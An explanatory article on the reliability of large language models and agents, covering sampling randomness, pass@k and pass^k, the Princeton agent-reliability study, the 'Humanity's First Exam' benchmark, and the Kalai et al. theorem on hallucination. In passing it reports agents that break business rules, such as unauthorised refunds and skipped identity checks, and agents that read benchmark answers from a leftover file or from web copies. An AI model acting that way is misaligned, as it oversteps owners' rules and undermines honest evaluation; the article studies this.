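# Reliability limits of large language models and the products that can be built on them

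## What reliability means for a product built on a language model

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. Companies have used this ability to build products, such as ChatGPT and Claude, that answer questions, write programs, summarise contracts and handle customer complaints. The strongest models solve problems that most professionals could not, but they sometimes miscount the mugs in a photograph or grant a refund that the shop's rules forbid. Anyone who sells a product built on such a model has to care about reliability, meaning how dependably the product gives acceptable results across repeated runs, reworded requests and ordinary faults, such as a database that fails to respond.

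### How a model produces text

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model scores "all" at 1.2, "the" at 0.9, "your" at 0.1 and "that" at −0.5. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one, here 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software picks one word, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. It repeats this several hundred times to produce an answer of a few paragraphs.

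Most systems pick each word at random, with more likely words coming up more often, because always picking the most likely word tends to produce generic, repetitive prose. Developers control this randomness with a setting called temperature, a number by which the software divides the scores before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95.

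The same request can yield different answers mainly because the model draws each word at random, weighted by probability. One run may draw "all" where another draws "the", and because every later word depends on the earlier ones, the two texts can end up very different. In a calculation, one unlucky draw can make the answer wrong. Hosted models still vary a little at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely word. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this to the load on the server, which affects how the arithmetic is rounded.

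The probabilities come from training. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. They then train it on examples of instructions with good responses, and finally on pairs of responses where people preferred one over the other. These stages adjust the network's numerical weights without producing a list of facts or rules that a product's owner could open and correct.

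### From a model to an agent

A model by itself only outputs text. To do anything else, it needs a scaffold, the ordinary software around it that supplies tools, memory and a loop. The scaffold sends the model a system prompt (standing instructions from the product's owner), a description of the available tools and the user's request. If the model's output is a tool call, such as a request to look up order 4471, the scaffold runs the lookup, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer or the scaffold reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of rounds.

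An agent is a language model running in a loop in which it takes actions and sees their results. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the sequence of steps in advance and the model only fills them in. Workflows are more predictable. Agents suit jobs whose steps nobody can list in advance, but they cost more to run and their errors can compound from one step to the next. In either case the customer gets the model and the scaffold together, and testing an agent means testing both.

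### Capability, accuracy and reliability

Capability is what a model can do at least some of the time. A model that solves a problem once in twenty attempts has the capability, but few products could rely on a success rate that low. Most benchmarks report average accuracy, the share of attempts that succeed across a set of tasks, which leaves out much of what a buyer would want to know.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked to aviation, nuclear power and car making, where engineers have long treated reliability as something separate from average performance. They break it into four properties:

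- consistency, meaning the same result when the same task runs again;
- robustness to rewording and to faults in the surroundings;
- predictability, meaning that the system's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds;
- safety, by which they mean a limit on how much harm a failure does.

They point out that accuracy does not distinguish an agent that fails on particular, known tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. By design, their consistency measure gives a perfect score on a task to an agent that fails it every time. No buyer would call that agent reliable, so the measure needs to be read alongside accuracy.

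*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) distinguishes between a model's "ceiling", which is what it can do given several tries, and its "floor", which is what it does every time.

### pass@k and pass^k

Suppose a model succeeds at some task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

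pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the chance that all k succeed is

pass^k = p^k.

Testers calculate pass@k and pass^k for each task, then average each measure across the whole set. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced the usual method of estimating pass@k. Pass@k suits programming because automatic tests can pick out the one working program among several candidates. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k for jobs like customer service, where the agent should handle the same request properly every time.

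The table shows three invented sets of tasks, each with an average accuracy of 90%.

| Tasks in the set | Average accuracy | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 90% of the time | 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% |
| Half succeed always, half succeed 80% of the time | 90% | 99.92% | 70.5% |
| 90% of tasks succeed always, 10% never | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the top row, four failures in a row have a probability of 0.1^4, or one in ten thousand, while four successes in a row have a probability of 0.9^4, or 65.6%. In the bottom row, nine tasks in ten succeed on every run and the tenth always fails, so repetition doesn't change the results. These two rows are the extremes for any set of tasks with an average of 90%. Its pass^4 must be between 65.6% and 90%, but can't be determined more precisely from a published accuracy figure.

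A model that succeeds 90% of the time can call for different products depending on how its failures are spread across tasks. If every task succeeds 90% of the time, retrying works as long as the builder has a verifier, meaning anything that checks an output before it is used, such as a test, a person or a second model. With a perfect verifier and four attempts, almost every request succeeds. Without a verifier, a customer who makes a similar request each week for four weeks has about a one-in-three chance of at least one bad result, and no one can predict which week it will come.

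If the same tenth of tasks fail every time, retrying them only wastes money. But because these failures are consistent, the builder can find them in testing, send those requests to a person and let the model handle the rest unattended. This depends on recognising a request the model will fail when it arrives, which may be hard if the failing tasks have nothing obvious in common. It also helps to check that the tasks are really beyond the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises that when a strong model fails a test across a great many attempts, the test is more likely to be broken than the model incapable.

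Telling the two cases apart requires running each task many times, because a few runs can mislead. A task with a 90% success rate will pass ten times in a row about 35% of the time. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes more generally that passing every test run does not establish a success probability of one.

The unbiased way to estimate pass^4 is to count combinations of runs. If nine runs out of ten succeed, there are 210 ways to choose four of the ten, and 126 of them avoid the failed run, which gives 60%. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power gives 0.9^4, or about 66%, and this method overestimates pass^4 on average.

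Both formulas also assume independent attempts, but real attempts often share features that can make their results correlated. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) lists a common prompt template, stored state and task difficulty as examples. For agents, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states a further condition, that earlier attempts must leave nothing changed for later ones. A test bench can meet this condition by resetting its database between runs, but an agent that has already sent a customer the wrong refund can't start again from the same state.

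### Three kinds of failure, and how to tell them apart

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. For example, a customer might ask a furniture shop's chatbot how long the guarantee on an office chair lasts. If the documents the chatbot was given do not include this information, it might answer "five years" when the correct answer is two.

A long task fails when an error at one step spoils the steps that depend on it, or when so many steps have to go right that one of them probably won't. For example, an agent reconciling sixty invoices might enter a dollar amount as euros on the seventh. The total will then be wrong even if the agent handles the other fifty-nine invoices and the addition correctly.

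An instruction-following error is output that breaks an instruction the model was given and was able to carry out. A support agent's system prompt might forbid refunds above £50 without a manager's approval. A customer sends several long, angry messages about an £80 kettle, and the agent refunds the £80. When the same request is short and polite, the agent applies the rule.

In practice, the cause of a bad result is often less clear than in these examples. Suppose a booking agent tells a customer "Your flight has been booked", but the airline's database has no reservation in that customer's name. Any of the three failures could have produced that sentence. Anthropic distinguishes the outcome, which is the state of the world at the end of a run, from the transcript, which is the full record of what the model received and produced during the run. The outcome shows that something went wrong,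 but the builder has to read the transcript to find the cause.

If the transcript contains no call to the booking tool, or only a call that returned an error, then nothing in the model's input supported the closing sentence, and it is a hallucination. The tool may instead have returned a confirmation, but for the wrong customer, because the agent miscopied the customer number at the third step. In that case the closing sentence was a fair reading of the input, and the error happened seventeen steps earlier. This is a long-task failure, and the place to look is the earliest point where the record differs from the facts.

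An agent may also confirm a reservation without looking it up first, even though the system prompt told it to. This is an instruction-following error only if the model was able to follow the instruction, which the builder can test by giving the same rule in a short, simple conversation. If the agent does the lookup there, it was able to comply. If it fails under every wording, it lacks the capability. Skipping the lookup is also not an instruction-following error if the owner wanted it but never wrote it down.

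The categories overlap. An agent that receives an error, skips the required lookup and announces a booking anyway has both hallucinated and broken an instruction. The first mistake in a long task will often be one of those two as well, and the "long-task" label is useful when most of the damage came from later steps relying on that mistake. It is useful for a builder to ask whether better information in the input, a check partway through, or firmer enforcement of the rule would have prevented the bad result.

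To find out whether a change makes the product more reliable, the builder has to make the change and rerun the task many times, since a single good rerun might have come out well anyway. The builder also needs to know exactly what ran before. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends recording the task and trial, the software versions, the budget, how far the run got and how it ended, along with the model, prompts, tools, memory and checks in use. If two parts of the setup change at once, the builder can't tell which one made the difference.

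### Why ordinary debugging does not carry over

Conventional programs fail too, but engineers have a dependable routine for handling failures. *Why Programs Fail*, a book on debugging, explains how to reproduce a failure, isolate its cause and fix it so that it does not happen again. Suppose a billing program charges no tax on orders dated 29 February. An engineer can reproduce the failure every time by entering that date, then find and correct the line of code that mishandles leap years. A permanent test for that date will catch the fault if it returns.

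Every stage of this is harder with a model. The failure may occur in only one run out of ten, so the engineer can repeat the customer's request exactly and see nothing wrong. Finding the cause is harder still. The essay *Why your boss isn't worried about AI* explains that bugs in ordinary software are in lines of code that someone can read, whereas a model's bad behaviour mostly comes from the combined effect of training data too large for any person to read.

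Retraining the model to fix a fault, or adding a sentence to its system prompt, can also change its responses to unrelated requests. The essay argues that developers then know only that the fault is gone for the prompts they tried. Even that takes many runs to establish. To show that a new prompt has cut a failure rate from 10% to 5%, a team needs more than 400 runs of each version at the usual statistical thresholds.

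The contrast is slightly overstated, because software that runs on many processors or machines at once can also fail intermittently. Programmers call a fault that disappears when someone tries to study it a heisenbug. The essay acknowledges such exceptions in a footnote. But a heisenbug normally has a definite cause in the code or the hardware, and an engineer who finds the cause can remove it, whereas many model failures can at best be made less frequent.

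Developers can sometimes remove a model's mistake by changing the scaffold, which is ordinary software. While building a coding agent, Anthropic found that after the agent moved to a different folder, the model made errors with relative file paths, which give a file's location starting from the current folder. The engineers kept the same model but changed the tool to require full paths, and the model then used it without error.

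## Why a model that can do a task does not do it every time

A better tool can remove a mistake that a model makes every time, but intermittent mistakes are harder to remove. Two models with the same capability can differ widely in how many intermittent mistakes they make. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), models answered 161 questions about scientific images three times each. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three-quarters of the questions at least once, but GPT-6 Astra got 63% right on all three runs, compared with 45% for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

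The two models differ in consistency, and average scores can hide inconsistency. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports a benchmark on which each model's overall score hardly changed from one run to the next, with a correlation of at least 0.98, but only 80% of the individual tests gave the same verdict on all three runs. Lucky and unlucky results on the other tests largely cancelled out in the overall score, which doesn't help a customer who gets an unlucky result.

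### Where the variation comes from

Much of the variation arises because the model picks each word at random, weighted by probability. Suppose that at one point in a calculation, the model assigns a 90% probability to the correct next step and 10% to an error it won't recover from. The model can do the calculation, but it will fail one time in ten.

Setting the temperature to zero would fix this case, because the model would always take the more likely step. But on another question the slip might have a probability of 55%, and a model that had succeeded 45% of the time would then always fail. A temperature of zero makes a model more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. Rabanser and colleagues also note that reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, don't let users set the temperature.

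Some variation remains even at temperature zero, because computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

A language model's scores are sums of many terms, and the order of addition can differ between runs. A server processes requests from many customers in batches, and the batch size affects how the software splits up the sums. This is the effect of server load that Thinking Machines identified. Rabanser and colleagues also mention the scheduling of work inside the chip, which can vary between runs.

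The resulting differences are tiny, and they matter only when the two most likely next words are almost equally likely. But a single changed word can still change what an agent does next, since a slightly different search query may return different documents.

Customers also vary their wording. "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" mean the same thing, but they are different inputs, so the model computes different probabilities from them. Rabanser and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task's instructions. Their current figures, published in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, cover 15 agents. Each agent's accuracy on the reworded tasks was between 76% and 96% of its accuracy with the original wording.

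All 15 of these agents lost less accuracy when their tools failed than when their tasks were reworded. The researchers injected faults, such as a service timing out, with a probability of 20%, and eight of the agents lost no accuracy. Some of the loss from rewording may have occurred because GPT-4o's paraphrases dropped details that mattered. The faults were also only a sample of what can go wrong in a working system. Even so, a builder who tests an agent with one fixed wording per task will probably overestimate how well it serves real customers.

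### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

Humanity's First Exam, which Kelly and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in November 2026, tests repetition and rewording together. It has 544 prompts that most people would find easy, in 136 families of four. In one prompt, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front with no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

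Each family has one original question and three variations. The variations change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on four attempts each, for a total of 16 correct answers. Kelly and colleagues call this measure family pass^4. The 18 models had no web search, code or system prompt, so the results reflect the models without a scaffold.

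The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on whole families. According to Faisal, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on families, Claude Fable 5.2 73.7%, and the weakest model 18.6%.

The best and worst models differ almost entirely in how often they repeat a success. On family pass@4, which gives credit for success within four attempts, the top five models all scored 100% and the weakest scored above 98%, so lack of capability explains very little of the inconsistency.

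If each of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, it would get 16 in a row right about 70% of the time (0.978^16). The actual figure is 92.4%, so its errors must cluster in a small number of families, where repeated testing can find them.

Small differences in the ranking deserve little weight because, with only 136 families, a score of 92.4% has a margin of error of roughly four or five percentage points.

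Kelly and colleagues classify 73% of the wrong answers as failures of visual perception. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, gives a finer breakdown, in which 31% of wrong answers misjudged a position, direction or path, and 23% miscounted objects. Images appear in 316 of the exam's 544 prompts, but even allowing for that, prompts with an image produced wrong answers at least about twice as often as prompts with text alone.

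Kelly and colleagues found that giving models more computation to reason before answering improved their performance on visual perception far less than on text and symbolic tasks. A likely explanation is that a model that misreads a picture then reasons from the misreading, and more reasoning steps won't correct it.

One question in an Artificial Analysis test was about a faint protein spot on a gel, an image in which a spot's position indicates the protein's weight. Grok 4.7 looked at the image 20 times, drew grids and reference lines, and still gave the wrong range, apparently because it measured from the printed label instead of the spot. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image once and answered correctly. Across the whole test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored about the same (60% against 59%).

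### Questions chosen because models failed them

Kelly and colleagues tried each candidate question four times on five models: the Pro and Flash-Lite versions of Google's Gemini 3.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They kept a question only if at least one model got it wrong at least once and reviewers agreed that a failure would look absurd. A fair objection is that choosing questions this way was bound to produce an exam that models sometimes fail.

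The scores are therefore not failure rates for everyday use. A model that fails 8% of the families in the exam may fail a far smaller share of the easy requests that customers send, because the exam leaves out every candidate that all five models answered correctly all 20 times. The 73% share for visual errors has the same weakness. It describes the easy questions that models still sometimes got wrong in mid-2026, and a product that handles only text will have a different mix of errors.

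Comparisons between companies may also be biased. *Embodied First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of agents on mostly simulated physical tasks, dropped tasks that GPT-6 Luna had solved in a trial run, and its limitations section warns that this may bias it against other models of the same family. Humanity's First Exam spread this risk unevenly over three companies, with two models from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Google's and Anthropic's models therefore had more chances to bring in a question that their successors also find hard. This could have slightly favoured OpenAI, whose models took the top two places on single attempts, but nothing published so far shows how large the effect was.

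The way the questions were selected does not explain the inconsistency itself. The leading models are newer than the five that Kelly and colleagues used as a filter, so nobody chose a question because GPT-6.2 Astra had failed it. The filter was also fairly loose. If each of the five models had a 99% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, the question would still have an 18% chance of getting in, because any of the 20 attempts could go wrong. With a 95% chance per attempt, it would get in 64% of the time.

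The single-attempt scores and the family scores come from the same hard questions, many of which the same model answered correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on another. The gap between the scores exists on tasks the models can do, though it is probably wider than it would be on ordinary requests because the questions were selected for producing occasional errors.

The exam doesn't establish that people are more reliable than models. Faisal reports that for each original question, at least three of four human raters answered correctly, but the raters' average accuracy was 90.8%. The top five models beat that average on a single attempt. A fair comparison on whole families would require people to answer each set of questions four times.

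### Agents on repeated runs

Tests made up of single questions leave out the tools, databases and long conversations that agents deal with. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models as agents and presented the results at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so the study doesn't cover the models that lead Humanity's First Exam.

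Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench, which simulates customer service, the agent talks to a customer, consults a database and carries out actions such as refunds and booking changes. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, so the group kept only the other 26.

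They ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it, and calculated twelve metrics under four headings.

| Dimension | What the metrics cover | Trend in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome; same kinds of action; same order of actions; steady use of time and money | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept after tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Near the maximum for faults and formats; modest gains for rewording |
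| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; the Brier score, which combines them | Calibration clearly better; discrimination better on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks a constraint; how much harm results | Markedly fewer violations |

The central metric is outcome consistency. For each task, the researchers take the observed success rate p̂, which is the number of successful runs divided by the number of runs. The score over T tasks is

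outcome consistency = (1/T) × Σ (2p̂ − 1)².

A task scores 1 if the model succeeds on all five runs or fails on all five. Four successes give (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36, and three give 0.04.

Suppose an agent attempts each of ten tasks repeatedly. Six succeed every time, one fails every time, two succeed four times out of five, and one succeeds three times out of five. For outcome consistency, the seven tasks that always end the same way score 1 each, the next two score 0.36 each, and the last scores 0.04. The average is 0.776. The agent's accuracy is 82%, but it succeeds every time on only 60% of the tasks.

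Figures from an early version of the paper are not comparable with those in the final paper and the tracker, which use a corrected formula. The early formula mistakenly gave a score of zero to every task whose five runs did not all agree. Under that formula, the agent in the example would have scored 0.70.

The corrected score describes only the runs that took place, and five runs give an erratic agent too high a score. A task that succeeds half the time should score 0, but over five runs it will score 0.2 on average. The score also depends on accuracy more than the paper's description of its metrics as "independent of raw accuracy" suggests. An agent with 80% accuracy can't score below 0.36, and one with 97% accuracy can't score below 0.88. This gives some support to the claim that sufficiently capable agents would also be reliable.

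The four most accurate agents on the tracker's leaderboard fit that pattern. Their accuracy is 75% to 80%, and their outcome consistency scores are 0.81 to 0.87, compared with 0.55 to 0.80 for the other eleven agents. But an agent with 16.7% accuracy has a consistency score of 0.80, higher than the 0.71 of an agent with 71.1% accuracy. The less accurate agent is consistent mostly because it fails the same tasks every time.

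Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability rose only a little. Most of the reliability gain was on τ-bench. On GAIA, Princeton's tracker shows GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 as no more reliable than the models they replaced. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks make it easier for models to behave consistently, while GAIA's open-ended tasks give them more ways to go wrong.

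The records of the agents' actions support this explanation. Agents chose similar kinds of action from one run to the next but took them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers think this is because a larger model has more ways to solve a task and so varies more in which one it uses. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, although their reliability improved less than their accuracy. The comparison may understate their advantage, because they ran at their default temperature while the others ran at zero.

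Calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual success, clearly improved, and Claude models did especially well. Good calibration does not guarantee discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence on each is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

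The tracker measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score about 0.5. The 15 agents score between 0.54 and 0.75. The most accurate agent, with 80.0% accuracy, scores 0.54. A shop that sent this agent's low-confidence cases to staff would catch few of its mistakes.

Safety improved more. The newest models broke far fewer of τ-bench's constraints, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity before changing a booking. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Most violations did limited harm, but Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging over many harmless runs could obscure a rare disaster.

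Faults in the tests can distort all of these figures. On the verified τ-bench tasks, accuracy rose for every agent, and calibration in particular improved. An agent that solves a task correctly and confidently looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve, which suggests bad answer keys were not the main cause of the variation.

On GAIA, the researchers found that agents could get the correct answers from a file left in their working folder or from copies of the benchmark on the web, and they blocked both. Their scaffold also lacked a piece of software, which made agents fail every task that involved an Excel spreadsheet. The outcome-consistency formula would give those failures a perfect score because the outcome was the same on every run.

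Rabanser and colleagues list further limitations. Their two benchmarks cover only a small part of the work that agents do, and they ran each with a single scaffold, so another scaffold might give different results. They used a language model to judge safety violations, and it can make mistakes. The choice of metrics and the equal weights in the overall score are partly subjective. Testing at temperature zero may also make agents look more reliable than they would be in products that use a higher temperature for better accuracy.

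## Why models state falsehoods with confidence

Repeating or rewording a question doesn't help if the model never learned the answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

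Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech argue that such answers are a predictable result of training, and they prove a lower bound on how often a newly trained model will produce errors. *Nature* published a later version of their paper in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

### What counts as a hallucination

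A hallucination must be plausible, presented as fact, and false or unsupported. The first two conditions exclude gibberish, fiction written on request, and answers that the model marks as uncertain. The third depends on what the output is checked against, which *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) calls the reference world. This is the real world for a general question, the source document for a summary, and the current state of the web page for an agent using a browser.

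Researchers often leave these choices unstated. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors surveyed, 23 thought confident errors should be kept apart from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work. Hallucination rates from different papers may therefore measure different things.

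A reasoning slip is a wrong step taken from correct information, such as adding up two invoices incorrectly. The false total fits the definition of a hallucination, and Kalai and colleagues count a similar error as one, in which DeepSeek-V3 found two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Slips are still worth separating from invented facts, because a model that slips already has the information it needs. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and counted correctly.

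Some false answers are outdated facts that were true when the training text was written. A model that names a company's previous chief executive is repeating what it learned rather than inventing a name, but a test scored against current records will still mark the answer as false.

A lie requires an intent to deceive. A model that makes up a birthday usually has no true date to conceal. To show that a model lied, a researcher would need evidence that it had the right answer and gave a wrong one to mislead. Getting the right answer by rewording the question is not enough, because people also innocently give wrong answers when they know better. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's.

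A summary can depart from its source without being false. Liu and colleagues give the example of an article about a company whose revenue of $2.1 billion missed a forecast of $2.3 billion. A summary saying that the company beat the forecast contradicts the article. One that adds the company's home city, which the article does not mention, may still be correct. Both count as hallucinations if the task was to report only what the article contains.

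Some cases are harder to classify:

- A passage in the model's input places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no address. Liu and colleagues point out that this contradicts the source but is true of the world, so the verdict depends on which of the two the task puts first.
- A model guesses a stranger's birthday and happens to be right. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of the field, counts correct answers without proper grounds as hallucinations. The statement is unsupported, so the definition above includes it, but a test that only compares answers with a key will miss it.
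- A model answers "possibly 3 July, but I'm not sure". Under Kim and colleagues' definition this is expressed uncertainty and not a hallucination, even if the date is wrong, because the reader has been warned.

Kim and colleagues also propose a test that separates missing knowledge from inconsistent use of knowledge. It asks the same question in about ten different wordings that add no hints. If any wording produces the right answer, the original error is a "semantic illusion", like the one about Moses. If every wording produces a confident wrong answer, the error is a "confabulation", a medical term for false stories that fill gaps in some patients' memories. The made-up birthdays that Kalai and colleagues analyse are an example. The measured rate of confabulation is an upper limit on how often knowledge is inaccessible, because trying more wordings can turn a confabulation into a semantic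 illusion but never the reverse.

### From generating text to classifying it

Kalai and colleagues' theorem is about base models, which have gone through only pretraining, the first stage of training. It rests on four premises.

1. Every plausible text is either valid or an error. "I don't know" is valid.
2. The training text contains no errors. Real training text contains plenty, so this premise favours the model.
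3. The base model approximates the overall distribution of the training text. This leaves out two trivial models that never err, one that always answers "I don't know" and one that only recites its training text.
4. A model that assigns probabilities to texts can also classify them. It labels a text "valid" if its probability is above a threshold and "error" otherwise.

The classification test consists half of valid texts, in the proportions in which they occur in training, and half of errors chosen uniformly at random. If there are |V| valid texts and |E| errors, the threshold is 1/|E|. The theorem, in its simplest form, is

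error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ,

where the error rate is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, and δ measures miscalibration.

The classifier can go wrong by accepting an error. The model gives each accepted error a probability above 1/|E|, so if the classifier accepts a tenth of all errors, the model generates those errors more than a tenth of the time.

It can also reject valid text. Suppose a tenth of the training text falls at or below the threshold. If the model is calibrated, about a tenth of its output does too. This output is all errors except for some valid texts, which make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's total output. Half of the test is valid text and half is errors, so the share of valid text rejected and the share of errors accepted add up to twice the overall misclassification rate, which gives the factor of 2 in the bound.

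Calibration here concerns the probabilities a model assigns to texts, not the confidence it states to a user. δ is the difference between the share of training text to which the model assigns a probability above the threshold and the share of the model's output above it. Suppose the shares were 80% and 70%. Scaling up all the probabilities above the threshold would then make the model better at predicting its training text. Pretraining adjusts the model to improve those predictions, so it should leave δ close to zero. In tests on multiple-choice questions, the GPT-4 base model was well calibrated and reinforcement learning made its calibration worse, which fits this account.

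Being calibrated in this sense doesn't require much knowledge. A model that gave every plausible text the same probability would have a δ of zero but would be wrong most of the time.

The term |V|/|E| is small when a question has many possible wrong answers. In the version of the theorem that includes questions, a question about someone's birthday has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the term is 2/364, or about 0.5%. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, which makes the term at least 1 and the bound useless, so Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions.

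The theorem lets us explain models' errors by the reasons classifiers fail, which statisticians have studied for decades. One reason is that the model is too simple. A model that looks only at the previous two words can't tell whether "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", and it will be wrong at least half the time on such pairs. Larger models have overcome that problem, but no model can work out a fact that follows no pattern.

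### Birthdays and the singleton rate

To estimate how many facts are missing from a model's training data, Kalai and colleagues use a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, 20 of which belong to species recorded only once. Any of those 20 would have been a new species if it had come last, while none of the other 80 would have been. The chance that the next bird is a new species is therefore about 20%.

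The singleton rate applies the same idea to training text. It is the number of questions the text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples. If 20% of birthday statements concern people whose birthdays are mentioned only once, then about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen.

For those people, the model's output can't depend on the true date. The classifier does no better than a coin toss, with a misclassification rate of one half, and doubling that gives back the full 20%. The exact bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

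error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is the number of wrong answers per question and N is the number of training examples. The third term allows for chance in which facts the training text happens to include. The table applies the bound to birthdays with a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration. The last column gives the most errors that a particular calibrated method would make, again with at least 99% probability.

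| Birthday statements in training | Allowance for chance | Lower bound on error rate | Achievable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 points | 19.3% | 20.0% |

That method memorises every birthday in the training text. For people whose birthdays aren't there, it abstains at the rate found in the training text and otherwise picks a date at random. With enough data the values in the two columns are nearly equal, so nobody can prove a much higher bound under these assumptions.

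A model can memorise the birthdays that appear only once in its training data, so its errors need not involve them. The method uses the number of these birthdays only to estimate how many are missing from the data.

The 20% is a share of mentions, not of people. If 100 million statements cover 20 million people mentioned once and 4 million people mentioned 20 times each, the singleton rate is 20%, although 83% of the people appear only once. A product is likely to make more errors than the bound suggests if its customers mostly ask about obscure people, and fewer if they ask about Einstein.

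Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of the theorem, which did not include questions or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Miao and Kearns tested that version in controlled simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) and found that hallucination rose roughly in line with the singleton rate. When they deliberately miscalibrated the model by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, hallucination fell by half in some cases. Both results agree with the theorem, although the simulations were much simpler than training a commercial model.

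*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that a developer could estimate a hallucination rate from simple counts of the training text if the model is calibrated enough. This limits the method's use for finished products, because later training can change the calibration.

### Why a model can avoid hallucinating

The theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and answers "I don't know" to anything they don't cover.

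The bound allows this because such a system is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense. For example, a model might give every birthday in its training text correctly and answer "I don't know" for everyone else. If the training text always states a date, and 20% of new questions concern people the text doesn't cover, then all of the model's output lies above the threshold but only 80% of real birthday statements do, so δ is 20%. This cancels the singleton rate of 20%, and the lower bound falls to zero or slightly below.

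In a talk titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala said that training after the base stage could in principle eliminate hallucination. The paper of the same name argues that hallucination persists because most tests give no credit for abstaining but may reward a guess.

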